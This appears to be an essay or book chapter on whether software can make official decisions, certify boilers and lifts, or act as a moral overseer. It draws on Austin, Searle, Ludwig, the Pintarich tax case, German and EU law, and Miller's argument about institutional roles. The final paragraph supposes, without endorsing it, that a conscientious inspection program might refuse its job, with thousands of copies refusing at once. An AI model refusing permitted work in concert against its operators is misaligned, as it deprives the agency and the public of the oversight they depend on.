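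Correcting such a program is also harder than changing a minimum. If the agency deletes the address, the program may infer it from other entries, and retraining may alter decisions that nobody had complained about. Tests can show that the program behaves well on boilers like those tested, but they offer less assurance about a new design. Inspectors should face the same test, and some would fail. So whether a machine defers more faithfully than an official depends on the machine and the official, and Harel and Perl wanted a conclusion that did not depend on either.

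### Reasons the applicant can use

One can object to the refusal of the laundry without a theory of authorship. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a just state must treat citizens as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. This idea, *publicity*, requires officials who apply the law to base each decision on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the particular case, and to ensure that the people affected can find out what those reasons are. A machine-learning program may meet neither requirement. It may refuse the laundry because the laundry's boiler resembles others that burst, which can look like convicting a man of theft because his neighbours steal. The calculation may also be too complicated for anyone to follow.

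The comparison with theft is unfair to safety regulators. Unlike a court, which convicts someone for what they did, a regulator deciding on a licence has to estimate what may happen, and nobody can do that without looking at similar cases. An inspector who distrusts a nine-millimetre boiler wall because that grade of steel corrodes quickly is also reasoning from other boilers. The owner can still reasonably ask for a reason related to her boiler, such as its steel, and object to one based only on her postcode.

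She may not need to know how the program works. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that *justifiability*, an algorithm's ability to let people understand why its decision is correct, serves them better than transparency. A printout of ten million numerical weights would be transparent but useless to the laundry. If the agency explained that boilers of this make tend to crack along one seam, the owner could have the seam tested, point out that a welder had already repaired it, or buy a different boiler.

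However, the justification for a refusal may have little to do with what caused it. Language models can write a fluent defence of almost any decision, and officials can also give good reasons for decisions they made for bad ones. If the seam really is dangerous, the justification still tells the owner what she needs to know to run a safe laundry. But a citizen who wants to know whether the agency treats all laundries alike needs more than the justification, because the program may have refused the permit because of the address.

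Bateman's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (2020) points out that public law assumes a decision-maker who can interpret complicated legal texts, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons. Software has since become much better at all of these, although a court might still hold that the legislature intended a person to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system cannot justify them. This describes what people will accept, and they might be wrong to reject an unexplained refusal that prevents a boiler explosion.

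Publicity does not require an explanation for every step. Nobody asks an inspector to explain how he recognises the maker's name on a boiler, so it would be odd to require an explanation when a camera is used instead. An agency could partly meet the demand for publicity by publishing its reasons for adopting the software and sending appeals to people who examine the boiler afresh and write down why they agree or disagree with the decision. The argument from publicity therefore allows a good deal of automation. It gives the laundry's owner strong grounds to object to an unexplained refusal, but not to claim that the refusal wasn't made in the public's name.

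### What officials work out together

Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, comes closer to Dorfman and Harel, but argues from how government offices work. An agency cannot look up the public interest, because members of the public disagree about what they want. Inspectors, their supervisors and elected politicians have to keep working it out. Much of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Officials argue about hard cases, tell politicians about problems in the law, and receive new directions in return. When this goes well, no single official's opinion of the public interest decides the outcome. A program that learns from data takes no part in this process, and Frost concludes that its decisions have only an "impoverished publicness".

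At the boiler agency, an inspector with doubts about the laundry might mention them to a colleague, hear that the last such closure put forty people out of work over a harmless defect, and ask the ministry whether the rules still made sense. The software only produces a score, and Frost fears that inspectors who only process scores will gradually lose the skill and habit of discussing such questions.

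The Dutch system shows why putting a person at the end of an automated process may not help. It approved low-scoring applications automatically. Applicants with high scores lost their payments at once while officials reviewed their cases. Nobody told the officials what had produced the scores, so they could hardly judge for themselves whether the suspicion was reasonable. Perl argues in *Beyond the Human in the Loop* that the usual emphasis on this kind of human oversight does not adequately protect fundamental rights, and proposes an adapted form of due process.

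Frost's other main example is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child welfare office introduced a screening program in 2016. The program predicts whether a child will be in foster care within two years of an investigation, and a high enough score automatically starts an investigation. Frost argues that the program takes the judgement about what counts as neglect away from the public. That seems overstated. People chose foster care as the outcome to predict, and people can set the score that starts an investigation. A citizen who thinks foster care is a poor stand-in for neglect can object, and the county can choose a different outcome. The program identifies which facts in the records are associated with the outcome. This is mostly not a political question, though it becomes one if the facts include a family's poverty.

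Frost expects the problem to remain even after software is no longer biased and opaque, but relies on opacity to explain why a program cannot join the officials' discussion. If opacity is the obstacle, software that people can question would reduce it. Frost was writing about programs that predict and classify, whereas a language model can answer an inspector's objection and revise its recommendation when it is told about the forty jobs. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) implies that this changes little, because it holds that AI systems have at most a delegated legitimacy and cannot take part in the communication on which legitimacy rests. It is not clear what requirement for taking part, other than being human, such a model would fail to meet.

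Frost admits that human agencies often fall short and claims only that they have a potential that software undermines. This is a better argument against automating a whole agency than against automating one refusal. An agency could automate a few hundred routine decisions and its staff would still have plenty to argue about, but if it automated nearly all its decisions, there might be nobody left who could tell the minister that the rules no longer made sense.

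### When the overseer is a company

Suppose the laundry needs a certificate from a private inspection company, and the company's software rejects the laundry's application. The company never claimed to speak for the public, and the engineers whom the software replaced did not speak for the public either, so the argument from authorship gives no reason to prefer them to the software.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) offers a way to extend public duties to private companies, by treating those whose decisions affect people's rights as agents of the public. Laws on discrimination and consumer protection already limit how these companies may make decisions, and outsiders cannot see how carefully they make them. But "agent" here has roughly the economist's meaning of someone whose choices affect another's interests and who is hard to watch. Such an agent acts at best for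 the public, not in its name, and a law against discrimination does not make a company's decision about a boiler the public's decision.

Large companies that set rules for what people may say or see online raise a different worry, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes as power without recognised authorship. If that is right, the problem already existed when the companies' employees made the decisions, and using software neither causes nor fixes it.

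The demand for reasons applies more easily to private companies. Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, applies the idea of public reason to automated decisions about housing and credit as well as policing, and an explanation is as useful to the laundry's owner from a company as from a ministry. The strength of her claim to one may depend on whether she can go elsewhere. If she can choose among six inspection companies, she can try another, but if the law requires a certificate from this one, it has much the same power over her as the agency did.

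In that case, Cordelli's objection to contractors becomes relevant. In her example, a company called WorkOpts was contracted to serve 1,200 welfare recipients, including people who were hard to place, and to find jobs for a tenth of the 1,200. Its managers also owed the shareholders a profit of at least 8 per cent. They met the contract's terms and the profit target by concentrating on the recipients who were easiest to employ, and nobody who was hard to place found work. Cordelli argues that the managers did not act in the government's name, because they interpreted the contract according to what was profitable for the company.

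An inspection company could build the same preference into its software by choosing a pass mark that suits its biggest customers. The software's decisions would then depend on a reason that the public had excluded, even though the program itself has no profit motive. A public agency might run the same program with a pass mark that its officials had defended before a legislature. Only the agency's decision about the laundry would have much claim to be the public's.

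## Certificates and approvals as acts that need authority

The laundry's owner also needs to know whether she is allowed to light her boiler, which is a more practical question than whether the public made the decision about it. If the agency's software passes the boiler on a second application and prints a licence, her insurer might still ask whether the document is a licence at all, given that no official saw it. The answer depends on how a document can change what someone is allowed to do.

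### Words that change a status

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people often use a sentence to do something rather than to report it. A bride who says "I do" at the right moment in a wedding is getting married, not describing the wedding. Austin called such an utterance a *performative*. It is neither true nor false, but it can fail. According to *How To Do Things with Words*, there must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be appropriate, and everyone must carry out the procedure correctly and completely. Some procedures are also meant for people with certain thoughts or intentions, and the participants should have these and act on them afterwards.

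If a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, the couple are not married. Austin calls this a *misfire*. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still promised, and Austin calls this an *abuse*. In another of his examples, a man smashes the bottle against a new ship, names it the *Mr. Stalin* and kicks away the chocks, although nobody chose him to name it. The ship does not get the name. Austin adds that this is so even if *Mr. Stalin* was the planned name, which makes the example a substitution test with a clear result, since the naming fails when the wrong person says the right words.

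It is unclear which kind of failure a licence printed by a program would be. The program may have no intentions, but a promise made without the intention to keep it still counts as a promise. Or a program may be the wrong sort of thing to take part in the procedure at all, like the monkey in Austin's example of a marriage that he calls a mockery. But no procedure exists for marrying monkeys, whereas a legislature could easily create one for licensing by software.

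John Searle, a student of Austin's, explains what such procedures achieve. A pocket knife cuts because of its shape, but you can buy lunch with a twenty-euro note only because people accept it as money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls the note's function a *status function*, one that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. The rule that assigns the status usually has the form "X counts as Y in context C", and such rules can build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and the contract as getting married.

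Searle thinks status functions always create powers, such as rights and duties, and that these give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. For example, a boiler's owner must leave it off until she has a licence, even if she has sheets to wash, but once she has one she may run it even if the neighbours would rather she didn't.

He also came to think that a status function needs no physical object to carry it. Most money is only a record on a bank's computers, and a payment is just a change in those records. A standing order can move a hundred euros from one customer's account to another's while everyone at the bank is asleep. So a person's legal position can change without anybody deciding at that moment to change it.

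### Three acts on one sheet

The laundry's licence might contain three sentences: the boiler's wall is nine millimetres thick, the boiler meets the standard, and the owner may operate it until next June. The first is a finding of fact, the second a verdict, and the third a permission. ISO/IEC's vocabulary divides certification into similar stages, but Austin's lectures help show that each can go wrong in a different way. The measurement can be inaccurate, the verdict can be unsupported by the evidence, and the permission can be void.

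The finding is separable, like any reading from the ultrasonic gauge, but the verdict is harder to classify. Austin calls verdicts, estimates and appraisals *verdictives*, and an official one both gives a judgment and changes the status of whatever is judged. When a cricket umpire gives a batsman out, the call is meant to be correct, and spectators can argue about whether it was. But the call also makes the batsman out, just as a jury's guilty verdict makes someone a convicted felon. A spectator with a better view may judge the catch more accurately, but the spectator's judgment doesn't make the batsman out.

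A welder, a rival laundry or a program could fully and correctly assess a laundry's boiler against the standard, but that wouldn't settle whether the boiler passes. That depends on whose verdict the rules treat as final. The rules can give this authority to a machine. Since 2025, Wimbledon has used cameras instead of line judges, and the system's line calls are final.

Giving permission is what Austin calls an *exercitive*, an act that exercises a power. He contrasts the verdict "It is yours" with the award "You shall have it", and assessing damages with awarding them. If the owner's brother tells her she may run the boiler, she still has no permission, even if he is the best boiler engineer in the country and the agency would have said the same. By the substitution test, permitting is therefore performer-dependent, but the test shows only that *some* authorised performer is necessary. The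 agency has its power because a statute granted it, and another statute could grant the same power to the brother.

A deployment sign-off also commits the official who signs it, who "formally assumes responsibility". Austin classes undertakings and guarantees as *commissives*, which commit the speaker to a course of action, and notes that permitting and authorising often do so too. A program could print the words "the agency accepts this risk", and a statute could make them bind the agency, which would then have to pay if the boiler burst. That would be a real commitment by the agency, but the US federal rules require a particular senior official to take on the risk.

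### How one agent's act counts as another's

An agency can't sign anything itself, so someone or something else always has to sign for it. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) explains how an act by one person or group can count, under the right conditions, as an act by another. For example, when a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy.

His simplest case is a spokesperson. The group must choose her and give her a message, and only her delivery of that message counts as the group's announcement. The audience must also recognise that she is speaking in her role. If she tells a friend over dinner that the firm is closing a factory, the firm has not announced the closure.

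Most proxies have more freedom than that. If a club lets its president hire the office staff and the president hires Mary Jones, the club has hired her, even if the members have never heard of her. Ludwig concludes that the club did not hire her *intentionally*, except in the sense that it intended to hire staff, or that its president intended to hire her. Proxies can also appoint further proxies, and large organisations depend on long chains of authorisation. For example, the US aviation regulator authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve work on its behalf.

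This account is much less demanding than Dorfman and Harel's. It requires authorisation and recognition, but not deference or a community of practice. It also offers a reply to Levenbook's objection that a minister who has never heard of a prisoner has not decided to put him in solitary confinement. Ludwig could accept this and still hold that the state put the prisoner there, because the state authorised the warden to make such decisions.

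Read strictly, Ludwig's definitions seem to exclude a program from being one of the links in the chain. A proxy has a *status role*, which is a status function that someone fulfils by exercising her own agency and has normally accepted. It is at least doubtful that a program accepts a job, as an inspector does.

But the agency may not need the program to be a proxy. Ludwig says that objects such as a royal seal can also have status functions, and so can whole types of object, such as banknotes made to an authorised pattern by an official mint. Nobody at the mint decides separately that each note is money. A legislature could likewise provide that any sheet the agency's program prints under stated conditions counts as the agency's licence. The agency would then be using the program as a tool, as a king uses his seal.

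The comparison with a printing press fits almost perfectly for the program that passes every boiler with a wall of at least eight millimetres. It fits less well for a program that has learned from accident records, because a printing press does not choose who gets the banknotes. An inspector who refuses a laundry a licence means to refuse that laundry, even if the agency as a whole does not. When the trained program refuses the licence, perhaps nobody meant to refuse that laundry, since the officials who adopted the program meant it only to refuse risky boilers.

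The refusal does not seem invalid just because no one intended it in particular. The club's members did not intend to hire Mary Jones in particular either, and their contract with her is sound. The lack of intention matters more to someone who wants to know the reasons for the refusal, since with the trained program they may not have been any person's reasons.

Ludwig also remarks that some actions, such as checking a calculation, are intentional by definition. A person cannot check a sum by accident. If programs have no intentions, then a program that compares two columns of figures is not, strictly speaking, checking them. Someone who only wants the errors found will still be satisfied with the program's list. The word would matter only if a statute required someone to "check" the figures, and the legislature could replace it with "compare".

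Authorisation also limits which of the software's decisions count as the agency's. If the vendor lowered the pass mark overnight without telling the agency, the agency could reasonably disown the next morning's licences, as it could disown the words of a spokesperson who departed from her message. Even when an act does count as the agency's, the agency may not be the only one to blame for it. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) describes as underexplored the conditions under which principals and proxies are responsible for what they do together, and this is so even when both are people.

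A rule, then, could make a machine's output count as the institution's act. This removes the objection that a machine lacks the authority, but it gives no reason to favour automation. A statute could also provide that the agency grants a licence whenever a coin lands heads, and those licences would be valid.

### A letter nobody decided to send

Some lawyers would object that a decision needs a mind behind it. An Australian court had to consider this question after the tax office sent a letter that its officer had not read.

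Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described the sum as "inclusive of" an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already waived nearly all of it in the letter and could not decide the same thing twice.

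The officer testified that he had not expected the sentence about interest to be there. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the request about interest was pending. He mistakenly believed that a more senior officer had to approve any waiver above $75,000, so he did not think he had the power to grant the request.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. The trial judge had not read the letter as a decision about interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that he thought neither the letter nor the circumstances showed the necessary deliberation. On appeal, all three judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, offered to clear the whole debt, but the majority held that there had been no decision to waive the interest. A decision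 generally requires both a conclusion, reached through a mental process, and an overt act that expresses it. There had been an overt act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, pointed out that the majority had taken this test from a case about a different question, which was when a refugee tribunal member's decision became final. That member had certainly made up his mind. Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but denied that they must. A court's order is a decision even if a clerical error makes it different from what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting such errors. Kerr also cited a dispute between two organisers who wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach in Broome on the same day. By giving one a permit, the shire had refused the other, whether or not anyone thought about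 the refusal.

Kerr proposed asking instead whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Authority still matters on this test, since people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. But the officer who handled Pintarich's request did have the power to waive the interest, and Kerr thought the case was no different from one in which the officer had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake, and signed it without reading it.

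In Austin's terms, the majority treated the missing thought as a misfire, while Kerr treated it as a flaw in an act that had taken place. Austin would probably have sided with Kerr. He rejected the idea that marrying is an inward, spiritual act and that the words are only its outward sign, and the majority's test comes close to that idea.

Kerr's practical argument is also stronger. The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would stay rare as officials came to rely more on automated systems, and he worried about the bank, which had lent money based on the letter. In the majority's favour, an agency should not have to honour every error its templates produce. But it can correct an error without denying that it made a decision. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a decision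 as void because of a serious legal mistake, though the Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that here.

The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), whose commentator found the inquiry intellectually engaging but of no practical use in running a modern tax system. The precedent is limited in two ways. The majority said that its test described decisions in general and might not fit every issue, and nobody in the case relied on a statute that authorised a computer to decide. Kerr mentioned one such statute, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decisions as the agency's own. Where Australia's parliament has made a rule like that, the officer's state of mind does not matter.

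### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which came into force in 2017 according to Ludwigs and Velling, explicitly states when an official decision needs no human. An authority may use automatic equipment to issue an administrative act without human involvement if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion about what to do nor latitude in judging whether the legal requirements are met (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

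One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets Germany's regional broadcasters issue notices for the household broadcasting fee fully automatically, again only where there is no discretion or latitude. A statute could presumably automate the eight-millimetre rule for boilers in the same way. A rule that the remaining risk must be "acceptable" would be harder to automate if the law left the agency some latitude to decide what that means.

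So the German legislature did not think that a person has to make every official decision. It reserved for people the decisions that require judgment, and the argument about acting in the public's name also became serious at roughly that point. The rule may change. The federal government's bill of January 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), amends other parts of the Act but not section 35a. However, a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag refers to a further version of the Act that applies from July 2027, so the present wording should be checked again then.

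In Austria, by contrast, a human being must approve every official decision in an administrative procedure, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a ministry's draft law. This requirement of an act of official will in each case rules out full automation. The draft would create a legal basis for fully automated written decisions, chiefly to save time and money. It would also let a chatbot take over officials' duty to guide people through a procedure, provided the authority makes sure the guidance is correct. According to the notes, the chatbot would leave a better record, because the system would store the whole conversation, while an official makes only a brief note when one seems necessary. In *KI in der Verwaltung*, a response to the public consultation, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) of the digital rights group epicenter.works welcomed a legal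 framework in principle.

In Austria, the requirement for an act of official will in each individual case depends on a subsection of a law, and a ministry has proposed a new section to bypass it. This suggests that the requirement is not inherent in the idea of a state decision.

European Union law instead gives rights to the people affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still insist that a person look at their case. The article protects individuals, so the laundry's owner could invoke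 it only if the decision were about her and not about a company she owns.

The Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to evade Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. The court cared about what determined the outcome, and a person who merely passes the outcome on does not change that. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, which would make it look less like a prohibition with exceptions.

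Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead governs the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 generally requires only that a person be able to intervene, not that a person make the decision, much as Dorfman and Harel require only that politicians *may* step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, where the Act usually forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 for uses such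 as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

None of these laws treats a human performer as inherently necessary. Germany reserves only discretionary decisions for people, Austria may give up its general reservation, and national legislatures can make exceptions to Article 22. Lawmakers may have good reasons for requiring people where they do, but those reasons must rest on something other than the nature of an official decision.

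### The engineer's seal

A professional engineer's seal is a harder case. American states require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for many buildings and bridges. The seal conveys that the design is sound, and it also certifies that the engineer was in *responsible charge* of the work. The model law of the national council of US licensing boards defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. Accordingly, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

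Suppose a stranger sends an engineer a complete design for a footbridge. She goes over it for an hour, sees nothing wrong with it, and is right: the bridge would stand for a century. She still may not simply seal it, because the seal would imply that she had directed work that she first saw that morning. (Some states let an engineer adopt another's design, but only after a review thorough enough to make it her own responsibility.)

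The society's Board of Ethical Review has applied this to AI. In its Case 24-02, an engineer used one AI program to help write a report and another to produce design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the design documents only a cursory review before sealing them, and the client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected to the engineer's failure to exercise responsible charge over the designs, not to the use of AI itself. Its opinions are advice about professional ethics and do not bind courts or licensing boards, but the reasoning seems right, and it would have been just as right if the designs had contained no mistakes.

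An engineer can therefore use a program as she would use a junior colleague or a calculator, as long as she really directs and reviews the work. Deciding how much direction is enough will become difficult as programs produce designs faster than anyone can examine them. An engineer who seals two hundred AI-generated designs a week may be in charge of them only formally.

### What a rule can and can't change

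When a boiler licence needs an inspector's signature, it is only because a rule requires one. The rule could name a program instead, and nothing would be false or missing. The seal on a set of plans also certifies that a named person supervised the work. A state could abolish the seal or let a program stamp the plans, and the stamped plans would be valid for every legal purpose, but the new rule could not make it true that a named person had supervised the work if nobody had. Similarly, a machine-made jersey may match a hand-knitted one stitch for stitch, and Parliament could let shops sell it as "hand-knitted", but the law would not change how it was made.

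Describing the output as "plans that an engineer supervised" may seem to break the rules of the substitution test, because it includes the performer in the output. The description is justified only if people have some use for the fact of supervision beyond getting a safe bridge. If they want supervision only because supervised bridges fall down less often, the engineer's seal is evidence of quality, like the independent laboratory's certificate, and better evidence could replace it. If they want someone who understood the design and can explain it when a crack appears, they need an agent capable of that. The need for a seal does not settle whether that agent must be human.

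Apologies and personal promises are clearer examples. A statute could make a letter from the hospital's computer count as the surgeon's apology, and the letter might even have legal effects, such as ending a complaint, but the patient would still not have heard from the surgeon that he was sorry. Few acts of oversight are like this. The closest is a sign-off meant to have a particular official personally take on a risk, because no rule can make her have considered a risk she never knew about. A rule can still make her liable for it, though that may be unfair to her.

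A licence would also depend on people accepting it, however the law changed. On Searle's and Ludwig's accounts, a status function exists only while a community accepts it, so a licence that a program prints is a licence because people are prepared to treat it as one. A legislature could not transfer this acceptance to a machine by ruling that the machine's acceptance counts as the community's, since that rule would itself have no force until the community accepted it. But people need not accept licences one at a time. Ludwig compares joining an organisation to signing a contract without reading the small print, and citizens accept most of what their agencies do in the same loose way. On this argument, people need only set up the arrangement and keep going along with it, and a machine could issue every licence.

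If the statute allows it, then, the owner may light her boiler with a certificate that no official has seen. Her neighbours may still object that someone should have thought about the danger to them before she lit it, and that a program that has never feared for anyone's life cannot do that. Changing the statute would not answer this objection, because it is no longer about authority.

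## Whether an overseer must be a moral agent

The neighbours who want someone to have thought about the danger to them may mean that only something with a sense of right and wrong can judge danger to people properly. Or they may want someone who will have to answer to them if the boiler bursts. Both complaints assume that an overseer must be a moral agent. A program that judged every boiler perfectly would resolve the first complaint but still leave the neighbours with nobody to hold to account.

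### Miller's argument about institutional roles

The philosopher Seumas Miller argued in *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends* (2023) that robots cannot hold institutional roles, and he made the argument at greater length in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025). Many of his examples are machines with bodies, such as armed drones, but the argument would apply equally to a program that inspects boilers.

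Miller distinguishes institutions from mere organisations. An organisation is a group of people who have arranged their work so as to achieve a shared end, which may be good, bad or neither. An institution exists to provide a collective good, as a police force provides security. His argument runs as follows:

1. An institutional role consists partly of rights and duties, many of which are moral.
2. Whoever holds such a role must recognise those duties, act for their sake, and use moral judgement where the rules run out.
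3. Robots cannot do this, because they neither choose their ultimate ends nor recognise anything as right or wrong.
4. Robots therefore cannot hold institutional roles, and can only be instruments of the people who do.

Robots could still do many jobs on this view. Two robots could lift a piano onto a truck together, each adjusting to the other, and robots that did such jobs every day might hold a simple organisational role in a warehouse. Miller also limits his claims to existing robots and their near successors, since nobody can yet test predictions about later ones. The journal accepted his article in December 2024, and his description of what machines can do is now more out of date than his argument.

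### Duties, ends and moral perception

Inspectors plausibly have moral duties. Miller derives a police officer's right to arrest people partly from the community's need for security, and a lift inspector's duty to check the brakes comes from the passengers' need for a safe ride in much the same way. But whatever checks the brakes need not have the duty itself. A hospital has a moral duty to keep donated blood cold, and it uses a refrigerator to do so. Miller partly concedes this when he says that robots might take over some roles if people "suitably adjusted" those roles to remove the moral part. An agency could adjust the inspector's role by leaving the duty with a chief inspector and having a machine take the measurements.

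He claims that people program a robot's ultimate purpose into it, so the robot chooses only the means. He thinks this excludes robots from the many roles in which people help decide what their institution is trying to achieve. In the Second World War the Allies wanted to win, but someone had to decide whether winning would involve dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. President Truman made that decision late in the war, and planners and pilots carried it out. No one could have predicted it in any detail from records of earlier bombings.

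An inspector chooses ends to a small extent whenever the law requires only that a lift be "reasonably safe". But a newly hired inspector with a fixed checklist doesn't choose the purpose of lift safety, and neither would a program. If holding an institutional role required choosing ultimate ends, most junior staff would not hold one. The lack of precedent for Truman's decision also doesn't show that only a human could have made it, since Truman had no precedent to learn from either.

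Miller spends much of the article arguing that robots can't recognise moral properties such as innocence. A camera can detect a uniform but not innocence, so a programmer who wants a weapon to spare the innocent has to write a rule about something physical instead, such as not firing at anyone who is unarmed. Miller gives several reasons why such rules fail. A spy who knows what the enemy's machines detect can dress as a civilian to evade them. A rule that suits one battle may be wrong for the war as a whole. Moral principles also depend on one another. Whether soldiers may put civilians at risk depends partly on whether the attack is necessary, so a rule about risk is incomplete without one about necessity.

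A case like the spy's can arise in building safety. A landlord who knows that inspection software checks for rust can paint over the rust. This could also fool a human inspector, but she might wonder why one part of an old machine has fresh paint.

These objections work well against robots as Miller describes them, machines that follow precise rules in a narrow field, but less well against language models. Nobody has to define unfairness in physical terms before asking a language model whether a tenant has been treated unfairly. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) reports that even ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, could judge morally difficult scenarios impressively. People also depend on outward signs. A soldier at a checkpoint has to infer innocence from clothes, hands and faces.

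Miller could reply that reaching the right verdict isn't the same as recognising why it is right. Following Kant, he distinguishes between not killing and not killing *because* it is wrong. He thinks robots can only do the former, since they care about nothing. Keshet (2026) makes a related argument about language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He holds that responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments and recognise its actions as its own. He thinks a model's output has only borrowed meaning, and that the randomness in how it picks words does not amount to choice.

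Kant's distinction helps us decide how much to admire someone, but it matters less to people riding in a lift. The lift inspector's motives, like those of the spy who licenses boilers, should worry them only if those motives make her unreliable.

### Checking a safety case and accepting a risk

Miller's best point is that officials need *discretionary moral judgement*, which they use when rules conflict or don't cover a case, for example to decide whether an end justifies the means. How much of this judgement an overseer needs depends on the task. Suppose a company wants to install a new kind of lift in a hospital and submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the lift is safe enough for that use. The company argues that any one of the five ropes can carry the full load, and that a brake will grip the rails if the car goes too fast.

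Most of the checking requires no moral judgement. A stubborn engineer who cared nothing for patients could do a good job of finding out whether the ropes are as strong as the company claims, whether the company tested the brake under realistic conditions, and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence.

Oversight does involve moral choices, because every test makes some errors and someone has to decide which errors to risk. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, accepting more false alarms as a result. Matthias thinks this partly moral decision was correct, but the designers made it only once, before the program was in use. A lift agency could also decide that it would rather close ten sound lifts than pass one with bad brakes, and let a program apply that decision.

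A danger that nobody has listed is harder to deal with. The company may have assumed that passengers trapped between floors can wait forty minutes for an engineer. That wait is a nuisance in an office, but it could kill a patient whose portable ventilator has half an hour of battery left. To notice this, the checker must know what counts as serious harm, and for whom. A program could know this without being a moral agent, much as a historian of religion can explain what offends believers without being a believer.

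Accepting the risk that remains after checking is a different task from the checking itself. Suppose there is still one chance in a million each year that a patient will die because of the lift. Someone has to decide whether quicker transfers for thousands of patients are worth that risk, which is the kind of judgement Miller has in mind. A program might give better advice than the hospital's director. But the director who accepts the risk also undertakes to answer for it, and whether a program could do that depends little on how well it judges.

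### Whether consciousness would make a difference

Miller also says that robots are not conscious, and that beings without moral emotions arguably cannot make genuine moral judgements. Suppose one lift inspector is a woman who dreads an accident and another is a machine that feels nothing. If both would pass and fail the same lifts and give the same reasons in every possible situation, including when nobody was watching, passengers would be equally safe with either. The woman may also stop feeling much after inspecting thousands of lifts, and this would not make her certificates any worse.

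*Black Box Deployed* takes roughly this position, which it calls moral functionalism. It judges a system by whether its observable behaviour reliably approximates human moral action, regardless of what the system understands or feels. The obvious objection is that nobody can observe behaviour in every possible situation. The woman's dread is some evidence of what she will do in an untested case, because we know roughly how people behave when they are afraid of causing harm, and we know less about how a machine will behave outside its tests. This is a good reason to test the machine more widely and to send people to unfamiliar lifts, but it weakens as we gather evidence about the machine.

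Functionalism is also a theory of consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes *computational functionalism* as the view that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If so, it doesn't matter whether neurons or computer chips perform them. Others think that consciousness depends on specific properties of living nerve tissue, which would rule out a program on ordinary chips. The survey discusses a proposal to adopt functionalism as a working hypothesis, because researchers can then search AI systems for the features that theories of consciousness specify. Keshet denies that functionalism shows language models to be genuine agents. While the dispute continues, a licensing office would have no agreed way to apply a rule that only conscious beings may inspect lifts.

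A tenant might still want a conscious lift inspector because she might value knowing that someone had imagined her falling and cared, much as a patient wants the surgeon to apologize in person. Better inspections by a machine would not satisfy that wish. The wish seems reasonable when a minister accepts a danger to a whole town, but a little odd for a yearly lift inspection.

### If some machines were moral agents

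Miller's objection would not apply to a future inspection program that understood moral reasons and cared about passengers, although the program would still need authority from a statute. It might also refuse to do the job, because an inspector with a conscience may decide that the agency's rules are wrong. If the agency ran three thousand copies of the program, they might all decide this at the same time.

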